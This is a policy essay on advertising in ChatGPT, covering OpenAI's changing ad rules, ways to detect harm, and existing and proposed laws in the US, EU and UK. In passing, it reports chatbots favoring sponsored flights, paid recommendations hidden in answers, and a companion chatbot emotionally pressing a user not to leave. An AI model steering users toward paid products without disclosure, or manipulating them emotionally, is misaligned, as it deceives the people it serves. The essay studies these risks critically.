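In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced ads with large product images. The company planned to test them in the United States, at first while ChatGPT was generating a picture for the user, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It said the ads would be labeled and separate from the generated picture. The format makes ads more prominent but does not extend them to new kinds of conversations. A regulator could test whether users can tell an advertiser's picture from one ChatGPT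 made for them.

OpenAI had also promised in February to prevent "narrow ads targeting". But advertisers can upload customer lists, and Cox's *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026) reported in October that these can contain phones' advertising identifiers as well as contact details. Cox's news site, 404 Media, had bought ads to test the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI replied that advertisers cannot see which users matched their lists.

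The minimum of 25,000 matched users stops an advertiser from singling out one person, but it doesn't limit what the people on a list have in common. A lender could upload the details of 30,000 former borrowers who had missed payments.

Much of the original protection remains. The November policy still bars ads from conversations about sensitive health conditions, personal vulnerability or emotional dependence, and OpenAI still rejects ads for gambling, alcohol and political causes. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, the exemptions for minors and for the more expensive plans also remain.

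### Erosion or careful expansion

This could be called erosion because OpenAI has opened valuable markets one after another while its ad revenue grew, and it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. A user who relied on the February announcement would now be wrong about where ads can appear.

But OpenAI said in February that its limits applied during the test and that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". It also said that answers would always stay independent, conversations would always stay private and users would always keep meaningful control, and it has not withdrawn any of those commitments. It approves health and finance advertisers individually and may ask for proof of a license. TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* called the July policy a "controlled test". TechWyse is a marketing agency whose clients may want to buy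 these ads, but the policy text supports its description.

Some changes also made the rules stricter or clearer. The July revision required advertisers to be truthful about their identity and business connections, and the November revision added examples of sensitive conversations.

OpenAI's internal data could help distinguish the two explanations. If the company expanded carefully, it should have measured how often ads mistakenly appeared in sensitive conversations and found the rate acceptably low before relaxing the rule in April. If commercial pressure drove the change, the company may have had no such figure or ignored a bad one. OpenAI said in March that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August that its measures of trust remained strong, but it gave no numbers either time. Trust is also a poor substitute for an error rate, since most users would never see a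 misplaced ad. A regulator should ask OpenAI for the error rates from before and after April.

Until then, the changes are weak evidence. Suppose 90% of companies with harmful ads and 60% of companies with harmless ads would relax their first rules within a year (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 0.10 probability of harm to about 0.14. That is right at the threshold for a rule that is easy to repeal, but far below the threshold for one that is hard to repeal. Evidence that OpenAI had relaxed a safeguard it knew was failing would have a much higher ratio.

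### Dependence on ad revenue

Growing dependence on ads is weak evidence that the ads are harmful, since a useful product also earns money. It matters because it lowers the chance that a later rule will succeed. In the earlier test, when that chance fell from 90% to 30%, the probability of harm needed to justify an easily repealed rule dropped from 40% to 14%. A government that put the probability of harm at 25% should therefore wait if a later rule has a 90% chance of success and act now if it has a 30% chance, even with no new evidence about harm.

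Regulators need the signal while the practice is still easy to change. If they wait until half of OpenAI's revenue comes from ads, the signal may come too late to help much.

OpenAI holds the figures and chooses which to publish. When it announced in August that its annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion, it did not disclose ads' share of total revenue or what spending depended on them. The number of advertisers is easier to follow. The Information reported that it rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. That increase suggests that political support for the ads could grow quickly, but many of those businesses may have spent a few dollars and left. A regulator would learn more from the number that spend money every month and get a large share of their customers from ChatGPT.

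A false alarm would probably come from a temporary peak, such as holiday advertising. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year avoids this problem, but ChatGPT's ads are too new for that comparison until 2027.

### Ads in sensitive conversations

If ads often appeared when people were grieving or in debt, that would be strong evidence that a safeguard was failing. OpenAI has nearly all the data on which ads appear in which conversations. Advertisers cannot see which conversations triggered their ads, according to Search Engine Land, so a lender would not know that its ad had appeared below a request for help with rent. Outsiders can still gather some evidence, since users can take screenshots and researchers can simulate such conversations.

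A few screenshots of ads in sensitive conversations would prove little. If ChatGPT had a million sensitive conversations a day and its filter failed to keep ads out of one in every thousand (both figures are invented), ads would appear in 1,000 of them daily. Journalists could find shocking examples every week even though the filter worked 99.9% of the time. A regulator needs to know the failure rate and whether it is rising.

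The definition of "sensitive" can also cause false alarms, since a commercial question about healthcare, like those SE Ranking tested, may reveal nothing personal. A system might instead miss sensitive topics, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a language model can reliably recognize them among billions of personal questions. If OpenAI's system misses a sensitive conversation, the company's statistics will not count an ad shown there as an error. Independent reviewers should therefore classify a sample of conversations themselves.

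### Unequal delivery

Researchers can look for unequal ad delivery early by simulating accounts. Researchers who did this in ChatGPT found more ads on accounts simulating lower-income users. OpenAI could check the result against real users. If the result is a false alarm, the most likely cause is that the simulated users talked about different things. Researchers could rule this out by giving every account the same prompts and varying only the signs of income.

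Even a real difference may be harmless. If poorer users see more ads for discount groceries, they might save money. More ads for expensive loans would be more worrying, so an audit should record what the ads offer as well as how many appear. OpenAI has banned ads for individual jobs and homes, where unequal delivery could deny people opportunities.

### Internal documents

A document showing that a company knew about a harm is powerful evidence, but it often arrives late. The tobacco industry's documents became public decades after the companies wrote them.

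*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains why companies may avoid recording dangers in their products, or even investigating them. It quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help the other side in a lawsuit. The paper proposes requiring risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. Requiring a company to study how its ads affect people in debt, for example, would make it harder for the company to remain ignorant of those effects.

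A leaked document can also mislead. An employee's worried message may describe a guess that later tests disproved, and the journalist who reports it may never see those tests. A regulator should ask for the whole study and find out what the company did next.

### Refusal of access

Researchers know at once when a company turns them down, so this signal takes no investigation to detect. But refusal is common. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that most real-world audits are done from outside the platforms because of legal limits and a lack of cooperation from the platforms.

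Companies can have a good reason to refuse researchers access to data, since researchers might expose private conversations, but they can also misuse that reason. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads with data from volunteers. Facebook cited its privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission, but the agency replied that its order did not require Facebook to block the research.

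A regulator could test the privacy explanation by proposing a safer arrangement, such as letting approved researchers analyze the data on OpenAI's own computers. If OpenAI still refused, the privacy explanation would be less convincing.

Refusal to give access also weakens the case for waiting, whether or not it is evidence of harm, because a government without access may learn nothing by waiting. The problem is worse if researchers cannot safely test from outside. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers who simulate users often hide this from the platform so that it treats the accounts normally. Hiding it can create legal trouble under anti-fraud laws. If access and outside testing are both blocked, the sensible response is a rule that opens one of them, since refusal alone does not show that the ads should be banned.

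### How much evidence to require

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent governments from ever getting it. Companies control much of the information and fund much of the research. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so regulators who require strong proof will tend to act on the harms that are easiest to measure. With chatbot ads, a regulator could measure how much users overpay for flights long before it could measure a gradual loss of independent judgment.

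S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the industry's tactics, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The word "always" goes too far. For example, people were right to ask for more evidence about subliminal advertising, and that evidence showed it did not work as its inventor had claimed.

On the other side, the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others argue, in an article quoted by Casper and colleagues, that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The investor Martin Casado wants governments to understand how AI's risks differ from those of existing software before they create new rules. The worry is that a government acting on speculation will choose the wrong target and impose costs that are hard to remove. Casper and colleagues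 reply partly by noting that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose, which is a reason to read it carefully but does not answer its argument.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what companies may do, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it, including by requiring them to keep records and report incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive regulation, but see it as a reason to adopt process regulation. Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence only before major commitments. They also support incident reporting, but do not give regulators a specific role in it.

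Critics of process rules also object that the paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that large AI companies have already promised to do much of it, but this answer applies less well to a small travel site with its own chatbot. Critics also argue that reporting leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers. That reply is mostly convincing, but lawmakers can also overreact to a misleading figure, as the screenshots of misplaced ads suggest.

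Some rules fall in the middle of this distinction. A ban on paid recommendations inside chatbot answers is substantive, since it limits what companies may sell, but it would cost little while OpenAI says it sells none. It makes more sense to set the standard of proof by how serious a mistake would be. In an ordinary civil case, a court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 0.5. In the earlier test, the threshold was 0.14 for an easily repealed rule on a practice that was hard to stop, so the civil standard would be far too strict. For a rule that was hard to repeal on a practice that could easily be stopped later, the threshold was 0.75, so the civil standard would be too lax.

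### Triggers fixed in advance

A government can settle part of this dispute early by deciding what evidence will trigger regulation before anyone knows whom the regulation will hurt. Companies then know what to avoid, and the government does not have to win a new political fight when the evidence arrives.

Britain tried this with fracking, which extracts gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure and can cause small earthquakes. After tremors near Blackpool in 2011, the government suspended fracking and later allowed it under a "traffic light" system. Companies had to stop pumping for at least 18 hours after a tremor of magnitude 0.5, which people can rarely feel, or higher.

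The energy company Cuadrilla began fracking near Blackpool in October 2018 and had to pause several times within weeks. It wanted a higher limit on tremors, but the government refused. In August 2019 a tremor of magnitude 2.9 shook homes in the area while Cuadrilla was not pumping. The government suspended fracking in England that November, after the industry's regulator found that nobody could reliably predict how large the tremors would be.

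The trigger partly worked. Seismologists outside the company could measure the tremors, pauses followed without a new decision by ministers, and the limit stayed in place despite pressure from the industry. But the pauses did not prevent the largest tremor, because the danger continued after the pumping stopped. Ministers still had to decide whether to end fracking, and a later government briefly lifted the suspension in 2022.

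Triggers can also be tied to the wrong measure. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment came close to that level within six months, while the economy still seemed too weak for higher rates. The Bank replaced the policy in February 2014 and did not raise rates until 2017. The mistake did little damage because reaching 7% only required the Bank to reconsider rates, whereas an automatic increase could have hurt the economy.

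Some AI rules apply only when developers use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger but defend such thresholds for reporting duties, where a false alarm causes only some unnecessary paperwork. These triggers can also lose their legal basis, as happened in January 2025 when President Trump revoked the US order behind one proposed reporting rule.

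A trigger for chatbot ads should therefore set off a mild response first. A regulator could simulate 10,000 conversations about grief or debt every three months. If more than 1% contained ads, the company would have to pause ads on those subjects until it fixed the problem, but a permanent ban would need a separate decision. If the true rate were 0.5%, the regulator would typically find ads in about 50 conversations, give or take 7, so chance alone would almost never push the count past 100.

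The company might try to recognize the simulated users and treat them more carefully than real ones. The regulator could reduce this risk by changing the accounts often and comparing its results with a sample of real conversations, reviewed under strict privacy rules.

The law would also have to set its own definition of a sensitive conversation. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default around medical, legal and financial advice, so its rules then allowed some placements they had previously prohibited. If a trigger had relied on the company's definition, the number of violations could have fallen that month while users saw more ads.

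## Whether early rules are legally and politically feasible

Secretly paid recommendations in a chatbot's answers are probably illegal already in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The hard part is proving that a company sold them. Governments have less power over the labeled ads that OpenAI sells, and new US rules on those ads would face constitutional limits and heavy lobbying.

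The main existing laws stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Law | What it does | Does it cover ChatGPT's ads? |
|---|---|---|
| US: Federal Trade Commission Act | Bans deceptive practices, including disguised ads | Yes |
| EU: Digital Services Act, rules for online platforms | Requires ad labels and bans profiled ads to minors | Probably not directly |
| EU: Digital Services Act, rules for very large services | Requires an ad archive, risk assessments and data access for researchers | From January 2027, at least for web search |
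| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Bans hidden advertising | Yes |
| EU: AI Act | Bans manipulative AI that is likely to cause significant harm | Yes, but most ads fall below the threshold |
| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Bans hidden advertising | Yes, for UK users |

### US law on disguised ads

The FTC can already act against deceptive business practices, including those involving chatbots, without a new law. In December 2015 it published a policy statement on ads that look like something else, such as a sponsored article laid out like news. Under that policy, an ad is deceptive if reasonable people would take it for independent content and the mistake could affect what they do, even if every claim about the product is true. A chatbot that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid, and does not disclose the payment, fits this description well. A box marked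 "Sponsored" below the answer does not fit it unless many users miss the label.

The law prohibits deception, but the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. It has to obtain an order and can seek a fine only if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook. A company that sold undisclosed paid recommendations could collect money for years and risk little more than an order to stop.

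The FTC can also demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how their chatbots affect children. It could send similar orders about advertising, which would give regulators some of the information they lack without requiring a new rule.

### European and British law

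The EU placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of its Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That tier is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), it will have to include its ad system in a yearly risk assessment, publish an archive of its ads and let approved researchers request data.

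It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission classified it as a search engine because it can search the web, and about 159 million people in the EU use that function. Many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the rest of the chatbot as a "related system", but the Commission has not decided whether it must.

The search engine classification also means that OpenAI probably has no direct duty under the Digital Services Act to label its ads. The Act's ad-labelling requirement and its ban on showing minors ads based on profiling apply to "online platforms", such as TikTok, and the Act treats search engines as a separate category. The Commission could still press for labels as a way to reduce the risks that OpenAI identifies.

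Consumer law already restricts some hidden advertising. Since 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing which ones are paid for. Authorities don't have to prove that such a result misled anyone. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result, but the directive also bans hiding the commercial purpose of a message when this could affect a purchase. Britain has a similar ban, and since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. These fines are a stronger deterrent than the FTC's power to order a company to stop.

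The AI Act's ban on manipulation has limited relevance to AI monetization. It covers AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques to push people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, but only if significant harm is likely. Steering someone toward one e-book over another would not qualify, but steering a person in debt toward a payday loan might, especially because the Act separately bans exploiting people's economic situation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that emotional manipulation gives chatbots unusual power to distort consumers' behavior, for example when a companion chatbot begs a user not to leave. Such pressure is closer to what the ban targets than a hotel ad is.

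### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The regulation would apply directly in every member state, whereas the directive depends on 27 national laws. It would also let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

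According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 of the Commission's proposal would extend the ban on profiled ads to minors beyond online platforms to services such as ChatGPT. It would also stop companies from targeting ads with especially sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or religion, but that category does not include debt. A company could still profile an adult who had told a chatbot about unpaid rent, because the Commission left out a broader ban on ads that exploit vulnerability, even though its own impact assessment had favored one.

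Another article covers features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, the Commission considered turning such features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the same outcome as with cookie banners, where confusing settings annoy people until someone proposes weakening the law.

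The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposed Digital Fairness Act. The Digital Services Act took 22 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the Digital Fairness Act would apply from around autumn 2029, including the planned 12-month wait before it applies. By then, ChatGPT ads would have been running in Europe for about three years.

### Bills in the United States

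Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by late August, along with three federal proposals. They work for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with corporate members. The tracker lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states. At least 14 of these laws require chatbots to tell people that they are not human, but advertising is a minor theme.

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, is the clearest exception. It applies to chatbots that offer something like therapy. Such a chatbot may advertise a product in conversation only if it clearly identifies the ad and discloses any business relationship behind it. The company also may not use what people type to decide whether to show them an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. Many people confide in ChatGPT, but the law probably doesn't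 cover it because OpenAI doesn't present it as a therapist.

In January 2026 three consumer groups proposed almost the same restriction for every chatbot. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), their model law, would bar companies from using a chat to choose or customize an ad. This would rule out matching an ad to the current question as well as building a profile. If someone asked ChatGPT about tents, OpenAI could not use that question to show them an ad for tents.

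The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) takes the opposite approach, allowing paid influence as long as companies disclose it. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, introduced the bill on 25 August. It would work as follows:

1. *Disclosure.* A chatbot's operator would have to disclose when a "commercial arrangement" had affected an answer. This includes paid mentions and rankings, commission links, competitors left out, and instructions or training data that a third party had funded.
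2. *Placement.* The disclosure would have to appear with the answer or before it, be visible without scrolling, and stay attached if the user saved or shared the conversation.
3. *Registry.* The operator would have to keep an up-to-date internal list of every arrangement that influences answers. Users could also ask whether a payment had affected any answer they received.
4. *Updating.* The FTC would have to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment and again every three years.
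5. *Enforcement.* The FTC could seek fines for a first violation. States could sue too, and so could anyone harmed, for their actual losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. A court could triple the $1,000 if the company had acted knowingly.

The bill covers operators with more than 50,000 monthly users, so it would apply to many travel sites and shops that build assistants on another company's model. It may not affect ChatGPT's current ads much, because it defines a commercial arrangement as one that influences an answer, and OpenAI says its ads don't influence answers.

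Research on AI reached Congress quickly in this case. *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, cites a recent study in which "almost all" models favored sponsored flights. If this is Wu and colleagues' study of travel assistants, "almost all" slightly overstates the result, since about a fifth of the models favored sponsored flights no more than half the time.

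Senator Markey introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and according to Gluck and Fryc it had passed committee by late August. As introduced, the bill would ban companies from advertising to users they know are under 18, profiling them, or letting a financial tie to a seller affect what the chatbot recommends to them. It would also let parents sue.

OpenAI already says it shows no ads to minors, so the ban would mainly turn its policy into a legal duty. The bill does not require companies to check ages, but a company would count as knowing that a user is a minor if a reasonable person would infer it from the circumstances. A company might still be safer in court without an age predictor like OpenAI's, which is an unfortunate incentive not to build one.

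Both federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its session ends on 3 January 2027. If they lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Free-speech limits on US rules

US courts treat advertising as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than political speech. Since *Central Hudson* (1980), judges have asked four questions about a law that restricts it:

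1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the law directly advance that interest?
4. Does it restrict no more speech than it reasonably needs to?

Courts apply an easier test, from *Zauderer* (1985), to laws that require companies to disclose information. The information must be factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception without unduly burdening the company.

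A "Sponsored" label would almost certainly pass the *Zauderer* test because it is factual, imposes little burden, and addresses a kind of deception that researchers have observed in experiments. Parts of Magaziner's bill are more vulnerable to challenge. A company that might be able to label every paid link could still argue that nobody can tell, across millions of answers, when a payment caused the chatbot to leave out a competitor. A compulsory warning that "this chatbot may be manipulating you" would also be at risk because it is a disputed opinion.

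A ban on targeted ads to minors would face the full *Central Hudson* test. The closest precedent is *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), which concerned a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco ads within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Supreme Court accepted the state's evidence that tobacco ads influence young people, but struck down the ban because it would have covered around 90% of the state's largest cities, leaving companies few places to advertise to adults.

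Unlike a billboard, a chatbot can show different ads to a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old, so a rule that applied only to known minors would avoid most of the problem in *Lorillard*, where limits meant to protect children also restricted advertising to adults. That problem would return if companies had to treat every user as a child until the user proved otherwise. A bigger weakness is that researchers have barely studied how chatbot ads affect teenagers, whereas Massachusetts had years of research on tobacco ads and a product that minors could not legally buy. A ban on profiling minors for ads would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on showing them any ads, because the government could justify the profiling ban on privacy grounds.

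A privacy justification is not always enough to uphold a law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing but let others use the same records for research. A law that let OpenAI use chats for almost any purpose except advertising could look similar. The model law by Winters and colleagues also limits other uses of chats, including training and profiling. They write that they drafted it to survive constitutional challenges, but no court has tested it.

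The legality of a ban on in-answer promotion depends on whether users know about the payment. Without disclosure, the promotion is misleading, and the government can prohibit it under the first *Central Hudson* question. With clear disclosure, a court would ask why a label isn't enough. The government could point to the e-book experiment, in which labels and a warning did little to reduce persuasion. The company would reply that the sponsored books were no worse than the others, so nobody had shown that the participants lost anything. A ban limited to loans and medicines, where bad advice can do serious damage, would be legally safer than a general one.

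Companies might also argue that a chatbot's answers are closer to newspaper articles than to commercial speech, which would give them much stronger protection. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company settled in January 2026, so the court never resolved the question.

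A US court applying these tests would not accept a fairly small chance of harm as enough to justify a rule, although it could be enough in the earlier calculation. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that a government restricting commercial speech must show that the harm is real, not speculative, and in 2018 it set a similar but less demanding requirement for compulsory disclosures. An American legislature that wants to restrict labeled ads early therefore needs to fund experiments first or begin with disclosure and record-keeping. European governments have more freedom because European courts protect advertising less strongly.

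### Proving that a payment changed an answer

Suppose a hotel chain secretly pays a chatbot company, and the chatbot's rate of recommending the chain rises from 10% to 12% of relevant answers. With about 3,800 answers from before the payment and another 3,800 from after it, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Software can collect that many answers cheaply, so detecting such a change is feasible, at least when the payment affects the answers everyone gets.

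Showing that money caused the change is much harder. The chain may have improved its hotels, or it may have paid someone other than the chatbot's operator. *Position* (2026) examines *generative engine optimization*, in which companies plant favorable material in reviews, forums and reference pages that chatbots later retrieve as evidence. The chatbot then promotes the product, but its operator has received nothing and may not know about the planted material. It is unclear whether Magaziner's bill covers this practice, because one of its definitions requires a deal with the chatbot's operator, while another could cover any payment that influences an answer.

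Checking the facts in chatbot answers would not help much, because an accurate answer can still steer people toward a product, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out. Regulators know this problem from social media, where a tagged brand in an influencer's post may mean a sponsorship or only a personal preference. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) reports that experts have to review huge numbers of posts, many of which contain no advertising. Chatbot answers are harder to police because most of them are private.

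Auditing methods are also immature. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) describes work on auditing language models for persuasion as "practically non-existent". *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) argues that bans on manipulative AI, such as the EU's, are enforceable only if someone can reliably detect the manipulation.

A finding by Maier and colleagues suggests a simple screening test. Asking first for a neutral comparison table removed nearly all of the sponsored flight recommendations. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same question with and without that request. If the recommended product often changed, the chatbot might have instructions to favor a particular seller. The test would miss influence trained into the model, because the table could be slanted too. A company that knew about the test could also prepare for it.

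Internal records would provide much better evidence. An investigator would want:

- contracts with advertisers and affiliates, and the payments made under them
- every version of the system prompt, with dates
- the source and funding of training data that mentions brands
- the code and settings of any software that alters the model's word choices
- the results of the company's own tests of how often it recommends advertisers

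Payments are the best place to start looking for hidden deals, because each deal leaves records at two companies. A regulator could compare a chatbot company's registry with the accounts of its biggest advertisers and ask about any payment that appears in only one of them. Employees can also report violations, and the U.S. Senate bill would protect those who do.

The registry in Magaziner's bill would be internal, so researchers and rival companies could not inspect it. The FTC could demand it during an investigation, but the agency would first need a reason to be suspicious. The right to ask the chatbot about payments has limited use because a language model does not automatically have access to information about its owner's contracts. The company would have to connect the model to the registry, and even then its answers might be wrong.

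Private lawsuits have a similar weakness, since people rarely sue over influence they never noticed. But if a whistleblower or an audit exposed a scheme, 10,000 affected users could claim up to $10 million at $1,000 per violation. Damages that large could deter secret payments even if discovery were unlikely.

### Lobbying and federal pre-emption

Technology companies have helped write many of the state bills. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Companies can get such an exemption by supporting a bill and asking for a narrower definition, without having to defeat the bill. For example, a law that covers only chatbots that simulate a relationship could exempt ChatGPT.

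Some of the industry's complaints are reasonable. Gluck and Fryc found that definitions of "chatbot" differ widely between states, so one product may face different duties in each. A small company would find it harder than OpenAI to keep track of these duties.

The industry prefers *federal pre-emption*, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit may discourage a state with a small legal budget from regulating.

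A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or a maximum that they may not. Magaziner's and Markey's bills both set a minimum, whereas the 1965 cigarette labeling law barred states from requiring more. Decades later, in *Lorillard*, the Supreme Court held that the labeling law, as Congress had amended it, barred Massachusetts' outdoor ad ban for cigarettes. The Court therefore considered the free-speech question only for cigars and smokeless tobacco, and struck down the ban for those products on that ground. In a negotiation over a chatbot bill, the clause on state law could therefore matter more than the wording of the label.

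Public opinion favors regulation, at least in general terms. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The laws in the tracker also have support from both parties. Of the sixteen, eight had Democrats as lead sponsors, four had Republicans, and the rest came from committees or a state budget.

But much of this support comes from concern about children, not advertising. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots. Many involve children, and some concern suicides. A hotel ad is unlikely to cause comparable outrage. Rules on advertising may therefore have the best chance of passing as part of a child safety law, as in Markey's bill, though this would leave adults unprotected.

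### The cost to people on free plans

Opponents of advertising rules can argue that the rules would leave people who can't afford a subscription with lower message limits or weaker models. This argument is weak against requiring ad labels or banning in-answer promotion and ads to minors, because these rules would threaten little of OpenAI's current revenue.

The argument is much stronger against the consumer groups' model law. If ChatGPT could not use even the current question to choose an ad, it could show only general ads, and advertisers would pay less for them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this halved OpenAI's ad revenue from its pre-holiday rate of $2 billion a year. The loss would be $1 billion, or about 83 cents a year for each weekly user. That seems too little to end free access, but the loss will grow if the business keeps growing, and the objection will get stronger.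 Early in 2026, before the ads began, the same rule would not have taken away anything free users already had.

A legislature could also test the claim by requiring OpenAI to report how much an average free user costs and how much ad revenue that user brings in. If OpenAI refused, the legislature could treat that as a reason to discount the company's warnings.

### Self-regulation

Industry's best argument for self-regulation is speed. OpenAI has revised its ad policies repeatedly since March and can correct a bad rule in an afternoon, while the EU's new rules may not apply until 2029. OpenAI also understands its own system better than any legislator does. If it goes too far with ads, users can move to Claude, which has none.

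Voluntary promises also have some legal force. OpenAI has told the public that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Secretly selling such influence would therefore be a clear case of deception, and the FTC could act on it without a new law. In effect, the company has already accepted a rule against the most worrying practice.

The first problem with relying on this is that competition can reward dishonest companies. *Position* warns that businesses that hide their promotion can do better than those that pay for labeled ads, which pushes everyone toward concealment. The warning concerns advertisers, but it applies to chatbot companies too. A company that sold recommendations undetected could offer a better free service than an honest rival. A binding rule would protect the honest company as well as its users. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT and the rising pressure to commercialise AI in 2026*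 (2026) expected other companies to wait while OpenAI took most of the criticism for introducing ads, and then to follow if the ads succeeded. Those companies have not necessarily made the same promises as OpenAI.

OpenAI's principles are more specific than many voluntary codes that tobacco and gambling companies adopted, but OpenAI wrote them, interprets them and holds most of the evidence on whether it follows them.

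A company can also withdraw a promise. The FTC warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive, especially if the change applied to data already collected. This protects existing chats better than future ones, because OpenAI could openly announce that it will use new conversations more freely. A law could require 90 days' public notice before a company weakens an advertising promise, to give users time to leave and regulators time to ask for the evidence behind the change.
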